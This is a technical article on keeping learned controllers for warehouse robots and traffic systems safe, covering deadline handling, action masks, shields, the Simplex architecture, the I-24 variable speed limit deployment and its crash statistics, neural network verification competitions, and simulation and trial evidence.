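The comparison favours the new program somewhat, because the coding agents developed it on the same five problems. On the most crowded floor, its first version completed only 54 tasks because the robots deadlocked and PIBT's backtracking took exponentially longer as more robots became involved. Later versions made better use of the one-second time limit, for example by simulating a few steps ahead before choosing a move. The agents worked only during development, so the finished program doesn't have to wait for a language model while robots are moving.

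These results show how many tasks a fleet loses when planning is slow or poor, but they provide little evidence about safety, because a simulated robot can stop instantly and without risk when its instructions are late, whereas a real robot moving at 2 m/s would need 2 m to brake.

### Punctual decisions from old data

A planner can meet every deadline and still make a wrong decision because its data are old. A robot moving at 2 m/s may be a metre from its last reported position if that report is half a second old. Al-Refai and colleagues include delayed observations among the conditions that a robust system has to handle.

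Data of different ages can be worse than data that are all equally old. Suppose one robot follows another at 2 m/s with a gap of 1 m. If the leader's position is current and the follower's is half a second old, the gap appears to be 2 m. The planner might then let a third robot cross between them.

Software can correct for the age of a position report by assuming that the robot has kept moving at the same speed. If the robot has been braking at 1 m/s², the estimated position is wrong by 12.5 cm after half a second and by 2 m after two seconds. To calculate that age, the software needs each report to include the time of the measurement, not the time it arrived, and the clocks on the robots and the server have to agree. If the clocks differ by 100 ms, the estimated position of a robot moving at 2 m/s is wrong by 20 cm.

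A plan is also partly out of date by the time it is ready. The 2023 winners' program planned the next moves while the robots were carrying out the previous ones, so it had to start from the positions it expected them to reach. That worked because the simulated robots always moved on time. Chen explains that in the 2026 competition, robots may fail to make a planned move because of simulated mechanical or communication problems. In one track, entrants are given the planner and write only a policy for handling these delays.

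Another approach is to avoid collisions without relying on timing. In a second experiment, with simulated warehouses run by the logistics company KNAPP, Eder and colleagues let a robot start a path only if the space it will pass through doesn't overlap the path of any other moving robot or the position of a stationary one. Robots that follow this rule can't collide on those paths, however late they are. The program completed 59% more orders an hour than KNAPP's own software in the one warehouse for which KNAPP had tuned that software, even though reserving whole paths could waste a lot of space. Some of the researchers work for KNAPP, and the team hasn't reported a test in a real warehouse.

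### After a missed deadline

When a new decision doesn't arrive in time, the simplest response for a robot or traffic signal is to repeat its last action. A robot can do this safely on a straight stretch that the planner has reserved for it. If it has 5 m reserved and needs 2.4 m to stop, it can continue for 2.6 m, or 1.3 seconds, before it has to brake. Repeating the last action is unsafe if that action was a turn or an acceleration, because the robot may leave its path or need more room to stop. A traffic signal can usually hold a green light for a few extra seconds, but if the road ahead has filled up, the cars it lets through may block the junction.

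The system could also switch to a simpler plan. This is unsafe if the computer starts preparing it only after the deadline, since whatever delayed the first plan may delay the second. The simpler plan may also conflict with moves that other robots have already started. The program for the KNAPP warehouses avoids both problems by allowing a move only if it already has a plan to bring all robots back to known positions afterwards.

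Slowing down gives late instructions more time to arrive and shortens the stopping distance. With a delay of half a second, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 1 m to stop, compared with 3 m at 2 m/s. But a slower robot occupies each part of the floor for longer. If it has to travel 4 m to clear a crossing, it takes four seconds instead of two, so it will still be there if another robot is due to enter after three seconds.

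Stopping is safe only if the robots behind can stop too. If a following robot brakes at the same rate but reacts half a second later, it needs a gap of at least 1 m at 2 m/s. A robot may also stop in a bad place, such as in front of a fire exit. A planner can reduce this risk by ending every reserved stretch at a place where the robot can safely stop and wait if it receives no further instructions.

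## Keeping a learned controller within safe limits as it runs

A planner that always reserves a place to stop protects robots from late instructions. Engineers can also protect them from wrong instructions by adding a safety guard, a simple component that checks each of the learned controller's proposed actions as the system runs and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. A guard can be short enough for engineers to verify line by line, which they can't do with a large neural network.

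### Masking forbidden actions

An action mask removes forbidden options before the controller chooses. Suppose a controller sets the limit on a motorway sign to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, and the limit may not drop by more than 10 mph from one sign to the next. If the next sign along the road shows 40 mph, the mask removes 60 and 70, and the controller chooses from 30, 40 and 50.

1. The neural network gives each limit a probability, say 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%, in order from 30 to 70 mph.
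2. The mask sets the probabilities of 60 and 70 to zero, because drivers would then meet a drop of at least 20 mph.
3. The software rescales the other three to add up to 100%, which gives about 17%, 33% and 50%.
4. The controller picks from those three limits.

This guarantee holds only if the mask has access to the speed shown on the next sign and always leaves at least one option. Here it always leaves 30 mph, because no sign shows a lower speed.

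The mask applies only to the immediate choice. That is enough for a rule about two neighbouring signs, but a moving robot can make a choice that is harmless now and leaves it with no safe choice a second later.

### Shielding

A shield allows only actions after which the system can still stay safe. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at up to three cells per step. At each step, it can keep its speed or change it by one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. It is now moving at speed 2 with five free cells ahead.

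A mask that forbids only collisions in the next step would let the robot speed up to 3. The robot would then have two free cells left. Even braking as hard as possible, it would cover two cells in the following step and one in the step after, so it would hit the wall.

Engineers can prevent this by working backwards before the robot sets off:

1. They list every combination of speed and free distance, and mark those in which every choice hits the wall at once, such as speed 3 with one free cell.
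2. They mark the combinations in which every choice either hits the wall or leads to a marked combination, such as speed 3 with two free cells.
3. They repeat the second step until they find nothing new to mark.

As the robot drives, the shield allows only choices that lead to an unmarked combination. With five free cells, it blocks speed 3 and allows speed 2. With six, it allows speed 3, because the robot would still have the three cells it needs to stop.

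The shield needs the robot's current speed and distance from the wall, and every possible outcome of each choice. The robot also has to start at a combination of speed and distance that isn't marked unsafe. If a wet floor can delay braking by a step and the engineers left this out of the model, the robot can hit the wall even though the shield works as designed. Eder and colleagues' program for the KNAPP warehouses applies a similar idea, but it requires a recovery plan before each move instead of listing every combination.

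### The Simplex architecture

A shield leaves the learned controller in charge and limits its choices. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces the controller when necessary. It has three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. At each check, the switch works as follows:

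1. It reads the current state of the system.
2. It works out the worst state the high-performance controller could reach before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the high-performance controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately.

The second step makes a large difference. The robot in the earlier stopping-distance example moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, and so needs 2.4 m to stop. If the switch checks every half second, the learned controller could accelerate to 2.5 m/s before the next check and cover about 1.1 m. The robot would then need another 3.6 m to stop. The simple controller therefore has to take over when an obstacle is within about 4.75 m, almost twice the original stopping distance.

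The guarantee depends on knowing which states the simple controller can recover from, how far the system can move between checks and how long the handover takes. The simple controller also has to keep working when the learned one fails, which it can't do if both run on the same computer and the learned one crashes it. Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the learned controller, preferably with some margin so that the system doesn't keep switching back and forth near the boundary.

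The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use this approach, called run-time assurance, for aircraft functions too complex to verify by the usual methods.

### Conflict monitors at junctions

Traffic engineers were guarding signal controllers long before anyone proposed a learned one. In the United States, the roadside cabinet that controls a junction's signals contains a conflict monitor, or a malfunction management unit in newer cabinets. The industry standard NEMA TS 2 specifies how the newer units behave:

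1. A technician prepares a program card that lists which movements may have a green light together. The monitor treats every other pair as conflicting.
2. The monitor measures the voltages on the wires that feed the lamps, so it doesn't rely on the controller's own account of what it has switched on.
3. If two conflicting movements have a green, yellow or walk signal at the same time, the monitor must ignore an overlap of up to 200 milliseconds, to avoid false alarms, and must trip by 450 milliseconds.
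4. Relays then disconnect the controller from the lamps and connect a separate flashing unit. Drivers see flashing red on every approach, or flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side road, until a technician resets the monitor.

This is close to a Simplex design with a very simple fallback. The monitor acts only after the conflict has begun, but in 450 milliseconds a car at 50 km/h travels just over 6 m, and a driver who was waiting at the line will hardly have moved.

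Engineers can therefore connect a learned controller to a junction without proving that it will never request conflicting greens. The guarantee holds only if the card is correct and the relays work. It doesn't cover a pedestrian still on the crossing or a queue that has filled the road ahead, because the monitor measures only voltages. The monitor also wouldn't trip if the controller kept a side street at red all afternoon.

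### Safety-rated sensing and braking on robots

Many warehouse robots have an equivalent safety layer. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires a person-detection system that meets performance level d, meaning it averages less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

A typical robot has a safety-rated laser scanner that sweeps a flat beam across the floor ahead. A safety controller, separate from the navigation computer, defines a protective field, the area that must stay clear. The field gets longer as the robot speeds up. If anything enters the field, the safety controller cuts the drive power and applies the brakes, whatever the navigation computer has commanded. This system doesn't need the wireless network, so it still works when the robot has lost contact with the planner.

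The standard's test objects represent a person's leg and a person lying on the floor. A flat beam near the floor can detect both, but it can pass beneath the raised forks of a truck or the overhanging edge of a load. The scanner also can't identify what it detects, so a loose piece of cardboard stops the robot just as a foot would.

### Learned speed limits on I-24

On Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, learned controllers have set speed limits for ordinary drivers since 8 March 2024. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 of them on a 17-mile stretch. Each controls the signs on one gantry, a frame over the road, and the gantries are about half a mile apart. The limits are meant to slow drivers down before they reach the back of a queue. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed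 Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports 70 million decisions affecting 55 million trips in the first year.

Every 30 seconds, each controller chooses a speed limit between 30 and 70 mph. It receives the speed and density of traffic from two nearby radar sensors, averaged over 90 seconds, and the limit chosen for the next gantry along the road. All 67 controllers use the same neural network.

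The team originally planned to use data from the road. According to Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), supply-chain and construction problems delayed the gantries until June 2023, so the team based the first algorithms on simulation. Training used a seven-mile model of I-24 with eight gantries upstream of a busy slip road. In each two-hour run, heavy traffic created a queue in the first hour, then traffic was halved in the second so the queue could clear. The team assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the speed limits. The reward penalised high limits in congestion. It favoured a gradual slowdown before a queue and high limits on a clear road. The team then tested the network on a simulation of the full westbound route, with 34 gantries.

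An open-loop trial followed and ran until 8 March. The controllers received live data from the road and computed limits that drivers never saw, and the team used the results to adjust the guards. Later versions of the software also go through about a month of this testing, then must pass a checklist at the transportation department before they control the signs.

### The guards on I-24

The software starts with the gantry farthest along the road and works back towards the approaching traffic, because each controller needs to know the next limit. Several checks come between the neural network and the signs:

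1. The mask removes any limit more than 10 mph above the one chosen for the next gantry. This enforces a rule in the US manual on traffic signs and signals. Limits may rise by any amount after a queue.
2. The speed-matching guard keeps the lowest and highest limits close to the actual speed of traffic. If the network chooses 30 mph while traffic is moving at 43, the guard raises the limit to 50, as long as this doesn't break the 10 mph rule. If it chooses 70 on a crowded road, the guard lowers the limit to the next multiple of ten above the traffic's speed.
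3. Another guard caps the limit at the legal maximum for that stretch, which is 55 or 65 mph in some places. Operators can set a lower cap for events such as roadworks.
4. The debounce guard prevents a single gantry from showing a higher limit than both of its neighbours. If drivers would see 30, 60 and 50 mph in turn, it changes the 60 to 50.
5. The traffic centre's own software checks the limits again before it posts them.

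*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a different formula for the debounce guard, which would change the 60 to 30. Both versions satisfy the rule, but the paper's version would keep drivers at 30 mph for another half mile.

The order of the guards also matters. Suppose the network chooses 70, 60 and 50 mph for three gantries in a row, but the middle one has a legal maximum of 55. The mask accepts all three choices. The cap then lowers the middle limit to 55, creating a 15 mph drop between the first two gantries, which the debounce guard doesn't correct. The traffic centre's final check may catch such cases, but engineers still have to verify the guards together because a later guard can undo what an earlier one ensured.

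Zhang and colleagues examined 34 million decisions from the first six months and counted how often the network's choice reached the signs without the later guards changing it. The widely quoted figure of 98% excludes the 12 gantries with lower legal maximums.

| Direction | All gantries | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum | Those gantries at peak hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards Nashville | 81.3% | 98.4% | 93.0% |
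| Away from Nashville | 87.4% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

Excluding those 12 gantries is reasonable, because the network never learned about lower maximums and the cap corrects it whenever the road is clear. The peak-hour figures are more informative about the network. Away from Nashville, the guards changed about one decision in seven at peak hours, when the limits mattered most. The 98% figure still leaves more than 3,000 corrections a day, and it counts a masked choice as the network's own, so it doesn't show how often the network would have chosen a limit that the mask had removed.

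### Better warnings than the earlier algorithm

Before the learned controllers, a rule-based algorithm set speed limits on I-24 according to the speed of traffic. Zhang and colleagues compared the two using 276 cameras that track individual vehicles on about four miles of the road. Over 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, they measured how often drivers about to slow below 30 mph had just passed a 30 mph sign. The rate was 88.6% for the learned system and 74.4% for the earlier algorithm, which ran in the background without controlling the signs. The reported 14% improvement is a difference in percentage points, and the share of missed warnings fell by more than half. False warnings were rare under both, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

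The learned system also responded faster than the earlier algorithm to unexpected congestion, such as a queue behind a crash. It took less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes, a reduction that Zhang and colleagues put at 75%. Reports in the traffic centre's database came more than nine minutes after the congestion began. Some of the centre's staff now treat an unusual drop in the limits as a sign of an incident and check the nearby cameras.

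These comparisons are fairly strong evidence for the learned controller because both algorithms used the same radar data. However, the comparisons are about warnings, and the effect on crashes is much less clear.

### What the crash figures measure

Zhang and colleagues report that the variable speed limits reduced crashes by 26% and secondary crashes (those that result from an earlier crash) by 50%. They compared the year before the signs went live, on 20 June 2023, with the year after, and they call the results preliminary.

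| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While limits were lowered, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| While limits were at their maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

These figures can't measure the learned policy, which controlled the signs for only the last 104 days of the second year. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation, the system followed predefined rules from September 2023 until the learned policy replaced them in March.

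The 26% isn't in the table and appears to be the sum of 14 and 12. The reasoning may be that without lower limits, crashes in slow traffic would also have risen by 12%. A rise is plausible, since crashes increased by about 19% on one nearby motorway and 9% on another. But the two percentages can't be added because they have different starting points. If crashes would have risen by 12%, the fall is from 18.4 × 1.12 to 15.8, or about 23%.

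Even the 14% is uncertain. It represents about 31 fewer crashes in a year, from 221 to 190. If crashes happen independently, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues also had to use radar records to work out when the limits would have been lower in the year before the signs existed. If those records made the road look more congested than it was, some crashes would be in the wrong row of the table, and the first row would appear to improve while the second appeared to get worse. Total crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so the rate per vehicle fell by roughly 5%.

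A later University of Tennessee study, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), uses a better comparison. It estimates how many crashes I-24 would have had without the new signs, based on crash records from three other stretches of motorway around Nashville. Rear-end crashes were 14.0% below the estimate and sideswipe crashes 3.2% below. Secondary crashes fell by 13.8%, far less than the 50% in the earlier study. The two studies identified secondary crashes differently, which may explain part of the gap.

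The result for serious-injury crashes is unreliable. Gu and Han report a fall of 18.1%, but their table lists 34 crashes where the model predicted about 29, a rise of 16%. A count of 24 would match the reported fall, so the 34 may be a misprint.

Gu and Han set out to measure the overall effect of the speed limits and lane signs, regardless of which algorithm controlled them. The transportation department separately evaluated the months when the learned controller ran, but it compared them with the same months of 2021 and 2022, before I-24 had variable limits, so its comparison also combines the effect of the signs with the effect of learning.

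Results from other roads suggest that much of the benefit comes from the variable speed limit signs. Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which variable limits reduced injury crashes by 18% and rear-end crashes by 20%, years before the first learned system of this kind was in use. In Virginia, a variable-limit system reduced the rate of fatal and injury crashes by 22% and that of rear-end crashes by 9%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026). The department nevertheless credits the AI system in Tennessee with a 14% reduction in crashes in its project summary, *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026).

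Tennessee didn't want to switch off its variable speed limit signs for an experiment, because drivers would have lost any benefits from them. It could instead alternate the learned and rule-based algorithms from week to week for a year or two. Drivers would have variable limits throughout, and the crash records would begin to show whether the learned algorithm makes a difference.

### What a guard cannot detect

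A guard enforces only the rules that engineers give it. On I-24, the speed-matching guard corrects the network only when the network chooses 30 or 70 mph. If the network chose 60 for a whole row of gantries above a stationary queue, none of the published guards would change the limits. All the guards were in place when drivers missed a warning in June 2024.

A guard also depends on its sensors. The speed-matching guard uses the same radar data as the network, so a sensor that reports 65 mph in a traffic jam can mislead both. When Zhang and colleagues used radar data to evaluate the warnings, the success rate appeared to be 98.0%, almost ten points higher than when they used cameras. A robot's safety scanner is better protected because it works separately from the navigation sensors, although dust or a badly placed bracket can still affect it.

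Some guards also make the system less useful. The transportation department wanted speed limits that drivers could easily understand, so it required the limits to stay close to the speed of traffic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more unusual ways to dissolve stop-and-go waves. The restriction may be worthwhile if it persuades more drivers to obey the signs, but they didn't measure how much less useful it makes the system.

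### Shields for many robots

A single shield for a whole fleet quickly becomes too large to compute because there are too many possible arrangements of robots to check, so researchers have tried to divide it into smaller shields.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly et al., 2021) compared one joint shield with several shields that each covered part of the state space. Both kept the simulated agents safe during training without making the final policies worse, and the divided version scaled better to more agents. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) split a joint shield into individual shields that work without communication between agents. Agents with individual shields performed about as well as those with the joint shield on several tasks. This could help a robot fleet that loses its wireless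 network, provided each robot can still observe what its shield needs as input.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2025) used assume-guarantee contracts to compute a shield for each agent in turn, so that each shield could rely on the guarantees of earlier ones. This reduced the computing time from hours to seconds. The agents also learned better policies from the same amount of training, because the shields prevented many useless mistakes.

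In these simulations, shielding reduced performance slightly at most and sometimes improved it. A real warehouse could lose more performance because its shields have to allow for greater uncertainty. Suppose robots 1 m long follow one another down an aisle at 2 m/s, brake at 1 m/s² and react after half a second. If the robot ahead is certain to brake no harder than 1 m/s², a gap of 1 m is enough, and a robot can pass every second. If it might stop dead, for example by hitting a fallen box, the gap has to be 3 m and a robot can pass only every two seconds, which halves the aisle's capacity at the same speed.

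### Safe from collisions but unable to move

A shield can also bring traffic to a standstill. Suppose two robots meet head-on in an aisle too narrow for them to pass. Each learned controller selects a forward move because its goal is ahead, and each shield blocks it. Reversing would be safe, but neither controller selects that move, so the robots can stay there indefinitely without breaking any safety rule.

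A rule against collisions is easier to enforce than a rule that each robot must eventually reach its goal. The guard can identify the exact action that would cause a collision. But however long a robot has waited, it might still reach its goal later, so the guard can never establish that it has broken the second rule. Engineers therefore have to replace "eventually" with a time limit. For example, if two robots have blocked each other for 30 seconds, a conventional planner could take over and order one of them to reverse. This again uses the Simplex design, but with a fallback that restores movement.

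The planner isn't guaranteed to succeed, because the collision rule has to take priority. If another robot has stopped behind each of the first two and can't reverse, no safe move is left. The shield therefore has to keep the second robot out of the aisle until the first has left, or the aisle has to be one-way. Both lower the aisle's capacity, but unlike the time limit, they prevent the deadlock.

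On a motorway, the same conflict appears as longer journeys. On the way into Nashville, Gu and Han found that the typical peak-hour delay per mile rose by 41.4% after variable speed limits began, and that congestion started about 20 minutes earlier. They suggest that the limits' cautious settings may be partly responsible. Traffic had also grown, and the average peak journey had already lengthened by 3.6 minutes in the year before the signs went live. It lengthened by another 2.8 minutes in the first year with them, then shortened by about a minute in the second. The transportation department, using a different baseline, reported almost no change in travel times. It remains unclear how much of the delay, if any, is a trade-off for fewer rear-end crashes.

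## What proof, simulation and testing can show

Two years of crash records from I-24 did not show how much the learned controller contributed. Engineers also need evidence before a system is put into use, and they get it from proofs, simulations and trials. A proof covers every case in a mathematical model, but it applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. A simulation can be more detailed, but it covers only the cases engineers run. A trial uses the real equipment but is usually too short to measure rare failures.

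### Checking every state of a junction controller

A model checker is a program that works out every state a system can reach and looks for a way the system could break a requirement. Suppose a traffic-light controller for a main road and a side street cycles through six settings: main road green, main road yellow, all red, side street green, side street yellow, all red. An ambulance may appear on the main road or leave it at any step, so the model has 12 states. The requirement is that an all-red step always separates the side street's yellow from the main road's green.

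1. The checker starts with the main road green and no ambulance, and lists every state that could come next.
2. It does the same for each new state until it finds no more.
3. If any step breaks the requirement, it prints the sequence of events that led there.

A programmer might write the rule "if an ambulance is coming and the side street isn't green, turn the main road green". The checker finds that if the ambulance appears while the side street is yellow, the main road turns green with cars still crossing. A tester could easily miss this, because it happens only when the ambulance arrives during the few seconds of yellow. Once the programmer changes the rule so that all red always follows yellow, the checker finds no violation in any of the model's 12 states, which proves that the model meets the requirement.

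The checker can also show that the side street might never get a green light. The main road can go from green to yellow to all red, and a new ambulance can then turn it green again before the side street gets a turn. This cycle can repeat forever. Engineers could guarantee the side street a turn between ambulances, but this would delay some ambulances. Even then, the proof would depend on every ambulance eventually leaving, an assumption that a detector stuck on would break.

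This model has no queues. Counting up to 20 cars on each of four approaches would raise the number of states from 12 to about 2.3 million. A modern model checker can handle that many, but each added junction multiplies the number, as does each added robot on a warehouse floor. If a neural network chooses the phase, the engineers also have to establish what the network can do.

### Bounding the output of a neural network

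Neural network verification means trying to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a given range. The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have, one layer at a time.

These interval bounds don't capture how neurons depend on each other. If an input x lies between 0 and 1, and neurons a and b both equal x, then a − b is always 0. But the method records only that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds it computes for a − b are −1 and 1.

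The error can grow with every layer. Suppose the next layer has one neuron that computes 2a − b and another that computes 2b − a, and both output zero if the result is negative, as neurons in many networks do. Both outputs still equal x, but the interval method calculates an upper limit of 2 × 1 − 0 = 2 for each, giving a range of 0 to 2. Another layer of the same kind gives a range of 0 to 4, and after ten such layers the calculated range is 0 to 1,024, although the true range is still 0 to 1.

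Loose bounds can't produce a false proof, because they always contain the true range, but they can leave it unclear whether a requirement is met. If the output must stay below 3, the method can prove this after one layer but not after two.

Better tools keep a formula for each neuron in terms of the input. In the example, 2a − b becomes 2x − x = x, and the bounds are no longer loose. They loosen again somewhat when a neuron outputs zero for part of the input range, because a single straight-line formula no longer fits. The tools then split the range into pieces and bound each piece separately. The number of pieces can grow quickly, since halving the range of each of 12 inputs produces 4,096 pieces.

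### The 2026 verification competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 such tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in the previous year's competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five of the sets show how much the difficulty varies:

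| Network's task | Parameters | Requirement | Proved | Disproved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft to turn | 13,000 | Advice follows set rules over a range of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | about 70,000 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the answer | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the answer | 0 | 36 | 9 |
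| Sorting images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the answer | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them don't alter the answer | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The type of network and the range of inputs can affect how hard a network is to verify more than the number of parameters does. The largest network was among the easiest to verify, and the small transformers were among the hardest. The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to roads, and it is discouraging because the tool found images that fool the networks in 36 of 45 cases and proved the requirement in none.

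The participants voted on which problems to include, the winning team proposed seven of the 24 sets, and some proposers had removed the easiest cases. The 94% therefore doesn't predict how often a warehouse or a city would succeed with its own network. The requirements are also narrow. Engineers can easily write down "the answer doesn't change if each pixel changes slightly", but not "the network recognises every cyclist". *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the size of networks and the limited range of properties that tools can express as current challenges.

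The tools make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but it gave ten incorrect answers on others, and the transformer set contains few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, although an AI coding agent wrote it in two months. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the tool.

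### From one decision to a moving vehicle

Each of these problems concerns a single decision. In a control loop, the network's output moves the vehicle, and the vehicle's new position and speed become the next input. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that verifying the whole loop is often harder, because the proof must cover the physics as well as the network.

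A separate competition covers these loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes one problem in which a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. The car ahead, initially between 79 and 100 m away, suddenly slows down. The network has to keep a gap of 10 m plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four participating tools proved that it does so for the next five seconds, for all starting positions and speeds in the given ranges, and none took more than about three seconds.

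The largest loop that any tool verified was a simulated quadrotor drone with 12 state variables, such as position, speed and tilt, controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. One tool took 33 seconds to prove that the drone reaches its target height and stays there until the end of a five-second run. Another divided the starting range into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. A third succeeded only after its developers made the starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

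The bounds that a verification tool computes get looser over time in a control loop, just as they do from layer to layer in a network. On a spacecraft docking problem with only four state variables, one tool's bounds widened over 40 seconds until they were useless, although the simulated flights looked stable. Training a controller on whole ranges of states can help. For a simulated robot that had to avoid an obstacle, the same tool verified a controller trained this way in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for an ordinary one.

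A proof that covers five seconds doesn't show what happens afterward. To extend it indefinitely, engineers have to show that the vehicle always ends the five seconds within the range of states where the proof began, so that the same proof applies again. The result also depends on how the system is modeled. Three tools proved that a network swings a pendulum into a target range in time, assuming that the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool modeled the updates as continuous and found a case in which the pendulum arrives late.

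The best results for many interacting loops are for systems without neural networks. Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved in 2011 that cars using a distributed form of adaptive cruise control don't collide, however many cars there are and even if new ones join the lane. The proof can cover any number of cars because each one follows an explicit rule about its distance from the car ahead. It assumes that every car obeys the rule and brakes as the model predicts.

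A comparable proof is not feasible for a warehouse fleet with a neural network in every robot. Even with four state variables per robot, a fleet of 198 robots has 792, compared with the drone's 12. Engineers can instead prove that a simple spacing rule is safe for any number of robots, and use a safety guard to enforce it on each learned controller.

### Choosing what to simulate

Simulation can handle all 198 robots at once, so the difficulty shifts to choosing the scenarios. Engineers usually start with recordings of normal operation, such as a week of orders or traffic counts. These contain realistic combinations of events but few dangerous ones, so engineers add scenarios from a hazard analysis, such as a robot stalling just past a blind corner, and vary the speeds, distances and delays. Trying ten values for each of six quantities gives a million combinations, so engineers normally run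 only a sample.

Random sampling rarely hits a rare failure. Suppose a collision happens only if a braking command is late and another robot is crossing ahead, and that each of these happens on one trip in a thousand. If they are independent, they coincide on one trip in a million. Importance sampling makes both events artificially common and corrects for this afterwards:

1. The simulator makes each event happen on one trip in ten, so about one run in a hundred ends in a collision.
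2. Each event is now 100 times too common, so each collision counts as only 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 of a collision.
3. If 10,000 runs produce 100 collisions, the weighted total is 0.01, and 0.01 ÷ 10,000 gives one collision in a million trips.

This saves a lot of computing, but the estimate is accurate only if late commands and crossing robots are independent. A crowded aisle could slow the wireless network, making late commands more likely when other robots are crossing. If another robot is crossing during half of all late commands, the true rate is one collision in 2,000 trips, 500 times the estimate.

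Engineers can also search for failures directly. A search program might record the smallest gap between two robots in each run, change the scenario slightly, and keep the changes that make the gap smaller. This can find a failure quickly, but it doesn't show how often that failure would occur.

A search that finds no counterexamples is weak evidence of safety. In the neural network competition, a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples by following the slope of the network's output. It found 1,007, compared with the winner's 1,182. But on a set of problems whose designers had hidden counterexamples from this kind of search, it found none, while the winner found 45.

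### Comparing a simulator with the real site

A simulator's results are evidence about a real site only if someone has compared the two. Engineers adjust the simulator to match one set of measurements and then test it on measurements they haven't used. For hourly traffic flows, they often calculate the GEH statistic,

GEH = √(2 × (simulated − counted)² ÷ (simulated + counted)),

and accept the model if the result is below 5 on at least 85% of roads. A simulated flow of 1,000 cars and a count of 1,150 give about 4.6, which passes. But if the junction ahead can carry 1,100 cars an hour, the simulated queue clears while the real one grows by 50 cars every hour.

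A simulator that reproduces traffic flows accurately may still be unsuitable for studying crashes. The standard driver model in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, is designed so that cars normally don't collide. To support a claim about near misses, engineers have to compare simulated near misses with real ones.

The Kuwait junction study and the KNAPP warehouse program have only simulated results. The speed-limit network on I-24 is a rare case that was trained in simulation and then used on a real road. At peak hours there, the guards still changed up to about one in seven of its decisions. Some of those corrections may reflect rules missing from the training rather than errors in the simulation, so the figure isn't an exact measure of the gap between simulation and the road.

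A digital twin starts from the site's actual orders, positions or traffic, which removes one source of error, but it still has to predict how robots or drivers will respond to decisions that nobody has tried there. In the Geekplus twin, the learned scheduler raised the flow of shelves by less than 4%. A 4% error in the learned scheduler's favour could account for the whole gain. The trial on the real floor can't rule this out, because the heuristic ran only in the twin. The operator could alternate the two schedulers on the floor and check whether the difference between them matches the twin's prediction.

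Choosing the best of several controllers in a simulator makes such errors worse. If ten controllers are equally good and the simulator misjudges each by a random error, typically 3%, the winner will look about 4.6% better than it is. Reinforcement learning compares far more than ten versions, so it can favour behaviour that scores well because of the simulator's mistakes.

Live data can also carry a sensor's errors into the twin. On I-24, the measured success rate of the warnings was almost ten percentage points higher with radar than with cameras. A twin that used only the radar data would match that data well but not reveal the difference. A team could test whether a twin is worth the effort by forecasting the effect of a new controller with both a twin and an ordinary simulation, then installing the controller and seeing which forecast was closer.

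### How long a trial has to last

If failures occur at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). This falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so after T hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one failure per million hours, they need about 3 million hours without a failure.

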